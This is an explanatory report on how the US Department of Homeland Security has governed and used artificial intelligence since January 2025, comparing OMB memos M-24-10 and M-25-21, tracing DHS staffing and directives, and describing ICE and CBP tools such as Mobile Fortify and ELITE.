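# Artificial intelligence policy at the US Department of Homeland Security since January 2025

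## The revoked executive order and the rules that replaced it

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the US cabinet department in charge of border security, immigration enforcement, disaster relief, cybersecurity and protection of the president. Two agencies do most of its immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the United States. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, polices the borders and ports of entry. Both use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, under rules that the White House rewrote in 2025.

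In April 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's secretary of homeland security, set up a task force to find uses for AI across the department. Its first assignments included screening cargo for goods made with forced labor, tracing fentanyl shipments and identifying victims of online child sexual exploitation. Six months later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave much of the government duties related to AI. Most of DHS's duties under the order concerned AI outside the department. The secretary had to convene an advisory board on AI safety and security, write guidelines for the owners of power grids and other critical infrastructure, and assess whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

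The order also covered DHS's own AI. In it, Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, to write minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB issued them on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo numbered M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024, seven weeks before President Trump returned to office, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI.

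### What fell with the order and what survived

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, in one line of an order that cancelled many of Biden's. Three days later he signed EO 14179, which declared a policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance" and began a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. It also gave OMB sixty days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on procurement, M-24-18. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a law review article, traces this sequence. Its praise may be partial, because Sorelle Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House.

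The revocation did not cancel M-24-10. It nullified the order and left agency actions under it standing, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). The memo also had legal supports that Trump's order did not touch:

- The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to give agencies guidance on their use of AI, including on how to limit bias and unintended consequences. OMB also rests on it the duty of each agency to publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036.
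- The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated that instruction, because OMB had not yet acted on it. It also wrote into statute the AI use case inventory, the public list of its AI uses that an agency must publish at least once a year.
- EO 13960, which Trump himself signed in December 2020, sets nine principles for government AI (it must be lawful, accurate, secure and accountable, for example) and created the inventory in the first place. Neither Biden nor Trump has rescinded it.

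After Trump revoked EO 14110, DHS still had to publish a list of its AI systems, and OMB still had to issue a memo to agencies. The AI Task Force didn't depend on the order either, because Mayorkas had created it earlier. The revocation ended the assignments Biden had given DHS directly and the presidential instruction to model the safeguards on his administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The post of Chief AI Officer, the official in each agency who promotes AI, keeps the inventory and oversees compliance, now rested only on OMB's existing memo, M-24-10. On the same day, Trump revoked EO 14091, a Biden order on racial equity from which M-24-10 took its definition of algorithmic discrimination. The memo remained binding for the next ten weeks, even though it still relied on the revoked order for that definition.

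### What M-25-21 requires

OMB published *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, on 3 April 2025, ten days after the sixty-day deadline. The memo replaced M-24-10, which it rescinds in its first paragraph. M-25-21 was still the governing memo in October 2026, when Wilkinson (2026) compared DHS's revised internal directive with it in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

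The memo's safeguards apply only to "high-impact AI". An AI use meets the definition when an agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
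- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB does not define "principal basis", but it says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. It also says AI can be part of a sensitive decision process without being high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the outcome. For example, if an app matches a face to a name and an officer then arrests the person, the officer's involvement alone does not take the app's use outside the definition. The agency can show that the use falls outside it if the officer relied mainly on something else, such as a passport.

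OMB presumes fifteen categories of AI use to be high-impact, and several describe the ordinary work of ICE and CBP. In law enforcement, the list includes risk assessments of individuals, identification of suspects, tracking of private vehicles over time in public, biometric identification (by face, iris, fingerprint or gait), social media monitoring, digital forensics and location tracking of people. A separate entry covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay in the country, including for asylum, detention and travel approval. Another covers one-to-many biometric identification in public places, which means checking one person against a whole database. Translation is also listed when the answers are legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency's decision.

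For high-impact AI an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare a plan to mitigate its risks. If the vendor withholds the code or data, the agency must test by other means, such as querying the system and observing its outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment on it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
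3. Monitor the system in use for failures and adverse effects.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Keep human oversight and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let end users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate".

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had done this. After that, an agency "must safely discontinue use" of any high-impact AI that does not comply. (The memo is dated 3 April, but Brookings gives 15 April for both the memo and the deadline.) In practice, safeguards that were due at DHS by 1 December 2024 were postponed by sixteen months. M-24-10 had allowed extensions of at most one year, each requiring OMB's approval.

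### Three ways out and an exclusion

The easiest way for an agency to avoid the requirements is to determine in writing that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition. An "appropriate agency official" makes the determination and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who may reverse it at any time. The memo's two passages on reporting these determinations to OMB are hard to reconcile. The body has the Chief AI Officer provide them on request, while the table of deadlines at the end has agencies report them directly and at least annually.

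A waiver lets the agency skip one or more of the required practices for a use it still classifies as high-impact. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, after a risk assessment specific to the system. The officer must find either that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground gives the agency considerable discretion, since the agency itself judges which operations are critical and what impedes them. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

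Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". OMB set no limit on how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last. Agencies must publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with reasons, as far as law and government policy allow. OMB does not require this for pilots, so outsiders are less likely to learn about them.

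The memo does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system. The term covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and systems that handle classified information. M-24-10 had the same exclusion. The minimum practices also do not bind the Intelligence Community, which includes DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis but not ICE or CBP.

Biden had covered national security systems in a separate 2024 memorandum. It was still in force in April 2025, when Thomson Reuters expected Trump to revoke or revise it (*OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements*, 2025). Trump issued his own memo in June 2026. It presses national security agencies to move faster on AI and work more closely with AI companies, while guarding the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

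### Clause by clause against M-24-10

OMB merged M-24-10's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. The phrase "principal basis" predates Trump's second term. It appears in both of the 2024 definitions, and OMB also told agencies then to consider whether the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision. The changes are in the rules around the definition.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
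|---|---|---|
| Core test | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision | Same |
| Reach of the presumption | AI that could "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome | AI that is a principal basis for a listed decision |
| Who can lift the presumption | The Chief AI Officer alone, after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", in writing |
| Pilots | No exemption; OMB encouraged them as a last stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt under conditions |
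| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, mitigate them, or stop | Monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law and mitigate |
| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No such duty |
| Opt-out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback |
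| Human review of the system | At least once a year | Periodic, "where feasible" |
| Appeals | For rights-impacting AI | For all high-impact AI |

The second and third rows probably matter most for ICE and CBP. Under M-24-10, a tool that merely influenced a listed decision, say by ranking people for agents to investigate, counted as rights-impacting until the Chief AI Officer found otherwise, and the officer had to report that finding to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21's presumption is partly circular because it applies only if an agency already accepts that the tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. It then presumes only that the decision has a significant effect. An agency that sees its tool as one input among many could therefore conclude that it has no presumption to rebut and no finding to publish.

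Friedler and Selbst judge that the set of covered AI stayed "largely consistent". That is right about the definitions but understates this shift in who has to justify what. A case outside DHS suggests how much the shift can matter. OMB lists pre-employment screening for federal jobs among the presumed high-impact uses, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer scrutiny (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

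The list of presumed uses also shrank. M-24-10 listed using biometrics or social media to decide who may cross the border, tracking people's location for immigration purposes, forecasting migration, and detecting emotion or deception. None of these has its own entry in M-25-21, which still lists biometrics, social media monitoring and location tracking, but only "in law enforcement contexts", which OMB does not define. ICE and CBP are law enforcement agencies, so the phrase, read naturally, still covers most of what they do with such tools. Migration forecasts and automated lie detectors do not clearly fit any entry on the new list, though either could still meet the general definition.

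M-24-10 required agencies to record whether their data identified protected groups and to check whether other attributes could stand in for race or age. They then had to measure whether the system worked worse for some groups, and stop using it for decisions if they could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 keeps only parts of this procedure, requiring the impact assessment to describe any data about protected classes and any planned measures against "unlawful discrimination". Friedler and Selbst find that it drops the words "equity" and "bias" and covers only discrimination that is already illegal. Trump narrowed that further in a separate order rejecting disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without intent. Software errors usually have unequal effects of this unintended kind. For example,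 a face-matching system can fail more often on one group even if its designer did not mean it to.

The loss of notice and opt-out is smaller for DHS than the table suggests, because M-24-10 had exceptions. Agencies could delay notice during an active investigation, and did not have to offer an opt-out when they used AI solely for criminal investigations or fraud detection. But these exceptions would not have covered everything, since much immigration enforcement is civil and applications for visas or asylum are not criminal investigations. DHS also no longer has to give timely notice to people who interact with a service that relies on AI and are likely to be affected by it, a duty under M-24-10 that could have covered travelers at an inspection booth.

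M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, though Brookings credits M-25-21 with adding public disclosure of waivers.

### Rules for buying AI

Alongside M-25-21, OMB issued M-25-22, a memo on procurement. It replaced M-24-18, which had required agencies to involve their privacy officials early and throughout a purchase, according to a fact sheet from OMB (2024). Under the new memo, contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices. According to Brookings, the memo applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, requires vendors to get an agency's explicit consent before using its non-public data to train commercial models, and urges agencies to buy American AI. It also gave the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, 200 days to build an online repository of sample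 contract language and other tools. Brookings cautions that OMB memos bind agencies, not companies, so vendors have to comply only with requirements written into their contracts or the procurement regulations.

OMB added to these rules with M-26-04, a memo on "unbiased AI principles" that Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted memorandum* dates to 11 December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where possible, existing ones. They must also obtain documents from vendors on how a model was trained and how it scores on tests of accuracy and bias. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must update their policies by 11 March 2026 and that the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The memo supplements the procurement rules and does not change the definition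 of high-impact AI or the seven practices.

### Continuity or deregulation

The White House presented the 2025 memos as cutting red tape. Lynne Parker, then the second-ranking official in the White House science office, said in a statement that they would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. MeriTalk reported that Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI.

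Brookings saw the new rules as reinforcing Biden's framework instead of dismantling it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told IAPP that the similarities showed a growing consensus on good practice. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described the new rules as having similar elements but being more flexible and leaving more to each agency. The Biden administration had tried to use federal buying power to create a market for trustworthy AI. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, argued in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the Trump administration treats the science behind that effort as an obstacle to adoption.

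Both positions have support in the text. The case for continuity rests on the principal-basis test, the testing, assessment and monitoring practices, the grounds for waivers, the inventory, and the duty to shut down AI that does not comply. M-25-21 goes further than the old memo by extending appeals to AI that affects only safety. The administration's claim rests on the pilot exemption, the weaker presumption, the deleted duties and an instruction to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept risk. Some cuts do not clearly support either side. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in the old memo and 9,700 in the new one, and allow that OMB may have dropped some passages because it found them redundant.

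OMB mostly kept requirements for work that agencies do internally and report to OMB, while the requirements it removed were mostly to notify people outside the agency, offer them a human alternative, or consult them. For agencies that use AI to single out individuals to stop or detain, this is a larger change than it seems if the new rules are read as a continuation of the old ones.

Those individuals also cannot enforce the remaining requirements, because OMB specified in both memos that they create no rights for the public. Compliance therefore depends on each agency's Chief AI Officer and on OMB's willingness to check. Anex-Ries, who approved of the text, also cautioned in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025) that the "true test" would be how OMB worked with agencies to put the requirements into effect.

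## The AI Corps and oversight of AI inside DHS

M-25-21 leaves most judgments about AI to the agency that uses it, so it matters who inside DHS has the skill and authority to make them. At the start of 2025 the department had a Chief AI Officer, privacy and civil rights offices that could review its systems, and a new team of in-house specialists called the AI Corps, all of which changed over the next two years.

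### The AI Corps

DHS announced the AI Corps in February 2024, with 50 planned positions. The team worked in the office of the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the department's technology. DHS modeled the team on the US Digital Service, a White House unit that lends technologists to agencies and that Trump later renamed the US DOGE Service. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) listed fentanyl trafficking, online child sexual exploitation and cybersecurity among the subjects the team would work on. DHS had hired 31 people by autumn 2024, according to FedScoop, and the team had about 50 by January 2025. The AI Corps drew more than 14,000 applications, many from people at companies such as Google and Meta.

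The Corps worked as a pool of experts for DHS's agencies and helped build DHSChat, a chatbot that DHS launched in December 2024 for about 19,000 employees. They can use it with non-public information, mostly for routine work such as drafting reports and summarizing documents. The reported saving of 30 minutes a day is the users' own estimate from early staff surveys, not a measurement.

The team began to break up within months of the change of administration. In April 2025, Nextgov/FCW's *Homeland Security CTO announces departure* cited a Federal News Network report that DHS was looking to cut the Corps. The same month, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem offered employees across the department deferred resignation (agreeing to leave at a later date), early retirement, or a buyout of up to $25,000. FEDagent's *Job Cuts Coming to DHS as Employees Offered Resignation Options* reported that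 they had until 14 April to apply.

Michael Boyce, the director of the Corps, left that month, and other members resigned or took deferred resignation. Boyce says that DHS fired nobody from the team in that period, but those who left were under some pressure, since DHS was offering people incentives to leave and was reportedly planning to cut the unit.

The AI Corps has likely ended, but DHS has not confirmed this. In March 2026, FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* said reports suggested that the team had disbanded and that DHS had reassigned its remaining members. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about the Corps. In the same article, Chris Kraft, who had led the Corps at headquarters, referred to "what we had" there. The Corps's apparent end was part of a wider loss of technical staff at DHS, which shed more than 800 IT managers in 14 months.

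Kraft is trying the idea again on a smaller scale. He became CIO and Chief AI Officer of the Secret Service, the DHS agency that protects the president and investigates financial crime, and in early 2026 he began recruiting ten AI specialists. They will help the agency's IT teams improve existing tools, such as software that reads license plates in poor-quality video, and expand others, such as the detection of counterfeit currency. In Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*, Kraft argued for having such experts "as federal employees, instead of just contracting for that capability". He also told FedScoop that a team inside one agency is closer to that agency's mission than a group coming in from outside.

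This arrangement has a narrower reach, since Kraft's group will serve an agency of 8,000 people, while DHS could send the Corps to any of its agencies, including ICE and CBP. Besides building chatbots, in-house engineers can test a product whose vendor withholds the code. An agency without such staff probably has to rely more on what the vendor tells it.

### Who is in charge of AI

Eric Hysen, who was CIO and Chief AI Officer under Biden, left in January 2025. David Larrimore, the chief technology officer, took over the AI work and led about 150 employees and contractors across the two roles. He left on 25 April. By the end of September DHS had made Antoine McCord Chief AI Officer. McCord had become CIO in March after working at Anduril, a defense technology company.

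Wilkinson (2026), in *Former DHS CIO lands back at Anduril*, reports that McCord was also acting head of information security and head of the Office of Biometric Identity Management. ICE's face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, searches that office's database, among others. Under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officer must both promote AI and enforce the safeguards on it, two duties that are in tension. At DHS, the same official also ran part of the biometric system that the safeguards were supposed to cover.

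McCord left in August 2026 and returned to Anduril. DHS spent about $148 million on Anduril's services in fiscal 2025 and $431 million in fiscal 2026, but the increase does not show that McCord steered money to the company. *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ethics experts did not call his or other officials' moves illegal, and that the people and companies involved deny wrongdoing. One of the other officials, deputy CIO Chris Granger, joined a contractor in late 2025, less than two months after its subsidiary won a DHS contract worth up to $983 million. The contractor says Granger had no part in the award.

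Kyle Schutt has been acting CIO since 31 August 2026. According to Jamison (2026), in *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer*, he is a software engineer who came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, and he also took over the biometric office. The announcement Jamison describes covers those two posts but not Chief AI Officer. Schutt may hold that post too, since McCord combined it with the CIO's job, but this is unclear.

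Less is known about the other bodies from the Biden years. The AI Task Force did not depend on EO 14110, but it is unclear whether it still operates. In January 2025, DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, which Mayorkas had filled with technology executives and others. This did little to weaken oversight of the department's own AI, because the board dealt with AI in critical infrastructure. M-25-21 kept the requirement that DHS have an AI Governance Board, a group of senior officials who coordinate AI across the department, but little about the board's work is public.

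### The 2025 strategy and compliance plan

M-25-21 required agencies to publish an AI strategy and a compliance plan by 30 September 2025. DHS met the deadline, but several other departments did not, according to a list kept by Carahsoft, a technology reseller.

The strategy mainly aims to remove technical obstacles. DHS plans to move to "continuous authorization", under which security staff monitor a system continuously instead of reapproving it periodically. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025) adds that DHS wants to give AI developers access to existing secure systems and to shared gateways, through which different programs can reach the same data or models. In the compliance plan, DHS named IT infrastructure and data governance as the areas it needed to improve, though it had listed no barriers the year before.

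The plan also deals with risk. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that DHS had written the risk management framework it promised in 2024 and had set out a detailed process for waiving minimum practices. Before granting a waiver, the Chief AI Officer consults the senior AI official of the agency concerned. DHS said it would record waivers in its public inventory. It did not make clear whether it had issued any, and no agency had confirmed doing so when the article was published.

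In the same month, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025) issued a more specific directive on how its staff must review, approve, track and monitor each AI system from planning to retirement. Staff must determine whether a system is high-impact, and must complete an AI impact assessment if the system affects civil rights, safety or access to services. The directive largely turns M-25-21's requirements into internal procedure, with named roles and reporting duties.

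### The Inspector General's audit and the cuts to civil rights staff

DHS's written procedures were already weak before Trump returned. In early 2025 the department's Inspector General published an audit that identified 20 areas for improvement. The auditors credited DHS with appointing a Chief AI Officer and making "notable progress" on policy. But DHS had never produced a plan for carrying out its 2020 AI strategy, and its privacy and civil rights checks were inadequate, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*.

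The auditors could not find clear rules on when AI needed a Privacy Compliance Review, in which the department's privacy office checks whether a technology follows the law and DHS policy. They warned that DHS might fail to complete these reviews in future. DHS agreed with all of the audit's findings. The audit came out soon after the inauguration, so these failings date from the Biden administration.

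In March 2025 DHS eliminated jobs at the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which could have helped correct problems with the department's AI. It also cut jobs at two ombudsman offices, one for immigration detention and one for applicants for immigration benefits. Tricia McLaughlin, a DHS spokesperson, said the three offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles" and often acted as "internal adversaries". She said the department remained committed to civil rights but had to streamline oversight.

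Two Democratic senators, Gary Peters and Dick Durbin, had warned Noem against the cuts a week earlier. They pointed out that the law requires the civil rights office to exist, and argued that losing staff would jeopardize the department's ability to meet its legal duties, according to Michigan Public's *Homeland Security makes cuts to civil rights and immigration oversight offices*. None of the public arguments was about AI, but the cuts affect AI oversight indirectly because people who believe that a face match or a risk score led to their mistreatment now have fewer officials to complain to. DHS has also reportedly removed privacy officials, and their colleagues must carry out the reviews that the Inspector General found lacking.

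### What happened to the face recognition directive

DHS issued Directive 026-11 on face recognition in September 2023. It barred staff from taking law enforcement or civil enforcement action based solely on a face match, and required human examiners to check potential matches first. It also prohibited "wide-scale monitoring" with the technology and set up a process for approving each use.

The directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 and disappeared shortly afterward, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. DHS later labeled its page for the directive "archived content". Whether the department also rescinded the directive is disputed:

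- Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in May 2025 that DHS "did not clarify" whether the directive still applied. They recommended that DHS restore it or issue a similar one.
- A DHS spokesperson said later in 2025 that the removal was routine website maintenance and not a change in policy, as Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reported.
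- Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit against DHS that the department rescinded the directive on or before 14 February 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes the complaint.

This evidence shows only that DHS took the directive down. The spokesperson's statement implies that the directive remains in force, and the claim that DHS rescinded it is so far an allegation. DHS could have settled the matter by telling the watchdog that the directive still applied, but it did not. Officers, courts and people whose faces agents have scanned therefore cannot be sure which rules apply.

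DHS did not fully comply with the directive even while it was public. The watchdog's staff found that the DHS privacy office had not done a required review of face recognition at airport checkpoints, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025).

### The AI directive and its waiver

Some of the same protections appear in Directive 139-08, which DHS issued on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The directive covers all AI, not just face recognition. According to *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025), it bars DHS from relying on AI output as the sole basis for enforcement actions or for denying government benefits. It also bars DHS from using AI for improper profiling or discrimination, or for "unlawful or improper" large-scale surveillance.

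The directive outlasted the executive order, and the Trump administration revised it in September 2026. Wilkinson found the new version mostly consistent with the old one, including a nearly unchanged ban on improper mass surveillance. DHS removed or edited passages on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now must ensure only that it "complies" with them. DHS must also share its custom-built models and code across the government and publish AI code as open source. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the possible gain in transparency, but cautioned that one agency could adopt a model that reviewers had cleared for another agency's very different mission.

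The most important change is a clause that lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. Bowman argued that a rule containing such a clause is not a rule. He objected that the officer can grant waivers without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notifying Congress or the public, and without setting an expiration date.

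A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this will restrain a determined officer. The condition should at least protect M-25-21's minimum practices, because that memo is government-wide policy and has its own tests for waivers. It protects the prohibitions less, because they are mostly DHS's own and M-25-21 has no equivalent list of banned uses. The Chief AI Officer could therefore lift the department's ban on improper mass surveillance without contradicting the memo.

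In the month the revised directive took effect, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that its own CIO's office would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. The directive bans only "improper" surveillance, so ICE will make the first judgment about what is improper.

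## The AI that ICE and CBP use in immigration enforcement

DHS's inventory is the fullest public record of the AI that ICE and CBP use. In December 2024 the department listed 158 active uses, compared with 67 entries in 2023. Hysen (2024) explained in *AI at DHS* that part of the increase came from changes in counting. DHS had found uses that it previously missed or withheld, merged near-duplicates, and separated real projects from ideas that nobody had carried out. Immigration Impact, an immigration policy site, attributed 105 of the 158 to the immigration agencies. ICE had 27, according to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025).

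DHS published its next annual inventory on 28 January 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses, including 83 at CBP and 51 at ICE. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) divided the active uses into three risk categories of 51, 108 and 46, a total of 205. The other 33 are probably retired or inactive entries, since DHS has kept such entries on its list before. Active uses therefore rose from 158 to 205, or about 30%, in thirteen months. FedScoop reported growth of nearly 37% because it measured from July 2025, when the active count had dipped to about 150. ICE accounted for much of the growth after that, adding 25 uses.

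These totals are a poor guide to how much officers use a tool. One entry can be a small pilot or an app that agents have used 100,000 times. Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app, has two entries because ICE and CBP each list it, whereas in 2024 a single entry covered all DHS employees' everyday use of commercial generative AI. DHS leaves out AI in national security systems and some off-the-shelf products. It has also been late to report other uses. The Inspector General found 66 that DHS had initially failed to report, including ICE's face recognition system. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that an ICE translation tool had been running since June 2025, although the January 2026 inventory listed it as not yet deployed.

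The main enforcement tools have five purposes:

| Purpose | Tool | In use since | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person | Mobile Fortify | May 2025 | In use at ICE and CBP |
| Find people to arrest | ELITE | June 2025 | On deportation officers' phones |
| Find people to arrest | ImmigrationOS | Contract signed April 2025 | Prototype due September 2025 |
| Score people | Hurricane Score | February 2019 | Retired by July 2026 |
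| Watch places | Surveillance towers | Before 2025 | In use as of December 2024 |
| Watch vehicles | License Plate Capture and Analysis | September 2025 | Moved back to a pilot by July 2026 |

Much of the technology behind these tools is older than the tools themselves. CBP announced face recognition at ports of entry in 2018. By December 2024, 14 of the 29 deployed AI uses that DHS classed as affecting rights or safety involved capturing or recognizing faces. The main changes since then are that officers have face recognition on their phones far from the border and ICE uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help prepare arrests.

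### Identifying a person

In a Mobile Fortify search, an officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends a photo to the Traveler Verification Service, the face-matching system CBP uses on travelers. If the service finds no match, the officer can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera. The app then checks the prints against IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. This description comes from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which bases it on a DHS privacy document that it dates to February 2025.

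The app shows the officer possible matches from CBP's systems, with biographical information. It can also read the text on identity documents. CBP owns the matching models and uses NEC, a technology company, as its vendor. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models, according to DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry in the inventory. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) adds that the results include whether the person has an order of removal. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). One traveler can have many photos on file, so this is not a count of people.

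ICE does not let people refuse a face scan. DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, including photos of US citizens, as 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported from the same privacy document. It also keeps photos that match nobody.

DHS argues that officers in the field often have little information about a person and, without the app, must search several separate systems. The app makes the search faster, and DHS says it also helps protect victims. It is probably most useful with someone who has no documents or gives a false name, but whose photo or fingerprints DHS already holds.

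DHS has described the face-recognition app that ICE and CBP use as a way to "determine or verify" who someone is. But WIRED reviewed DHS records and found that the app does not verify identity and, as designed, cannot reliably identify people on the street. The investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, cites one estimate that the app has been used over 100,000 times. WIRED also reported that DHS approved the app only after abandoning its own privacy rules.

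The way face recognition works supports WIRED's point. The software turns a photo into a set of numbers and measures how close they are to the numbers for stored photos. To verify an identity, it compares a face with one record, such as the photo in the passport that the person presents. To identify a stranger, it searches a large database and returns the closest candidates, and even the closest may be someone else, especially if the person has no record there. Even if the software confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search of 100 million photos would return a wrong match for about one in ten people who were not in the database. Operators can require a closer resemblance, but then the software misses more true matches. Poor light and awkward angles, which are more common on a street than at an inspection booth, make both errors more likely.

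A match is therefore a lead that an officer has to confirm with other evidence, such as documents or fingerprints. In the procedure DHS described, officers scan fingerprints after a face search fails, not as a routine check on a successful one.

404 Media has reported that the app misidentified one woman twice and that agents have used it on US citizens. These cases don't establish how often the app makes errors. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using it, warning that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of color. DHS told 404 Media that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", but later listed the app in its inventory.

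### Finding people to arrest

ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, helps ICE decide where to look for someone. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies it to Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the part of ICE that arrests and deports people. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry, a commercial language model reads criminal records and warrants, extracts addresses and standardizes them. The tool adds the addresses to leads. Officers review the leads, decide which they can act on and share those with other offices.

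DHS justifies ELITE by saying that addresses in free text take a long time to find by hand, and that officers make better decisions with better leads. The department stresses that officers check the AI's output before they act. This check matters because even when a model correctly copies an address from an old warrant, officers may go to a home that the person has left.

ELITE produces dossiers on targets, maps their locations and gives officers a "confidence score" for the accuracy of the information, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). DHS's entry covers only the app's AI component, which extracts addresses. The distinction between that component and the whole app became important when DHS decided which safeguards ELITE needed.

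Five ICE officials told Loftus the app comes installed on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said new recruits could open it before clearing their background checks. DHS never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although Loftus says the law requires one. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus.

Another Palantir tool uses language models to review and categorize the tips that ICE receives. This saves staff time, but if a model misreads or miscategorizes a tip, an investigator may pursue an innocent person or overlook a serious report.

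ICE hired Palantir to develop a platform called ImmigrationOS for $30 million. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists three functions from the contract papers: helping ICE identify and arrest the people it most wants to remove, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and making the logistics of deportation more efficient. ICE called the platform an enhancement of its existing Palantir case management system, not a replacement, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*. The contract does not establish how much of the platform works or which parts use AI, and ImmigrationOS is not among the three Palantir tools that FedScoop found in the January 2026 inventory.

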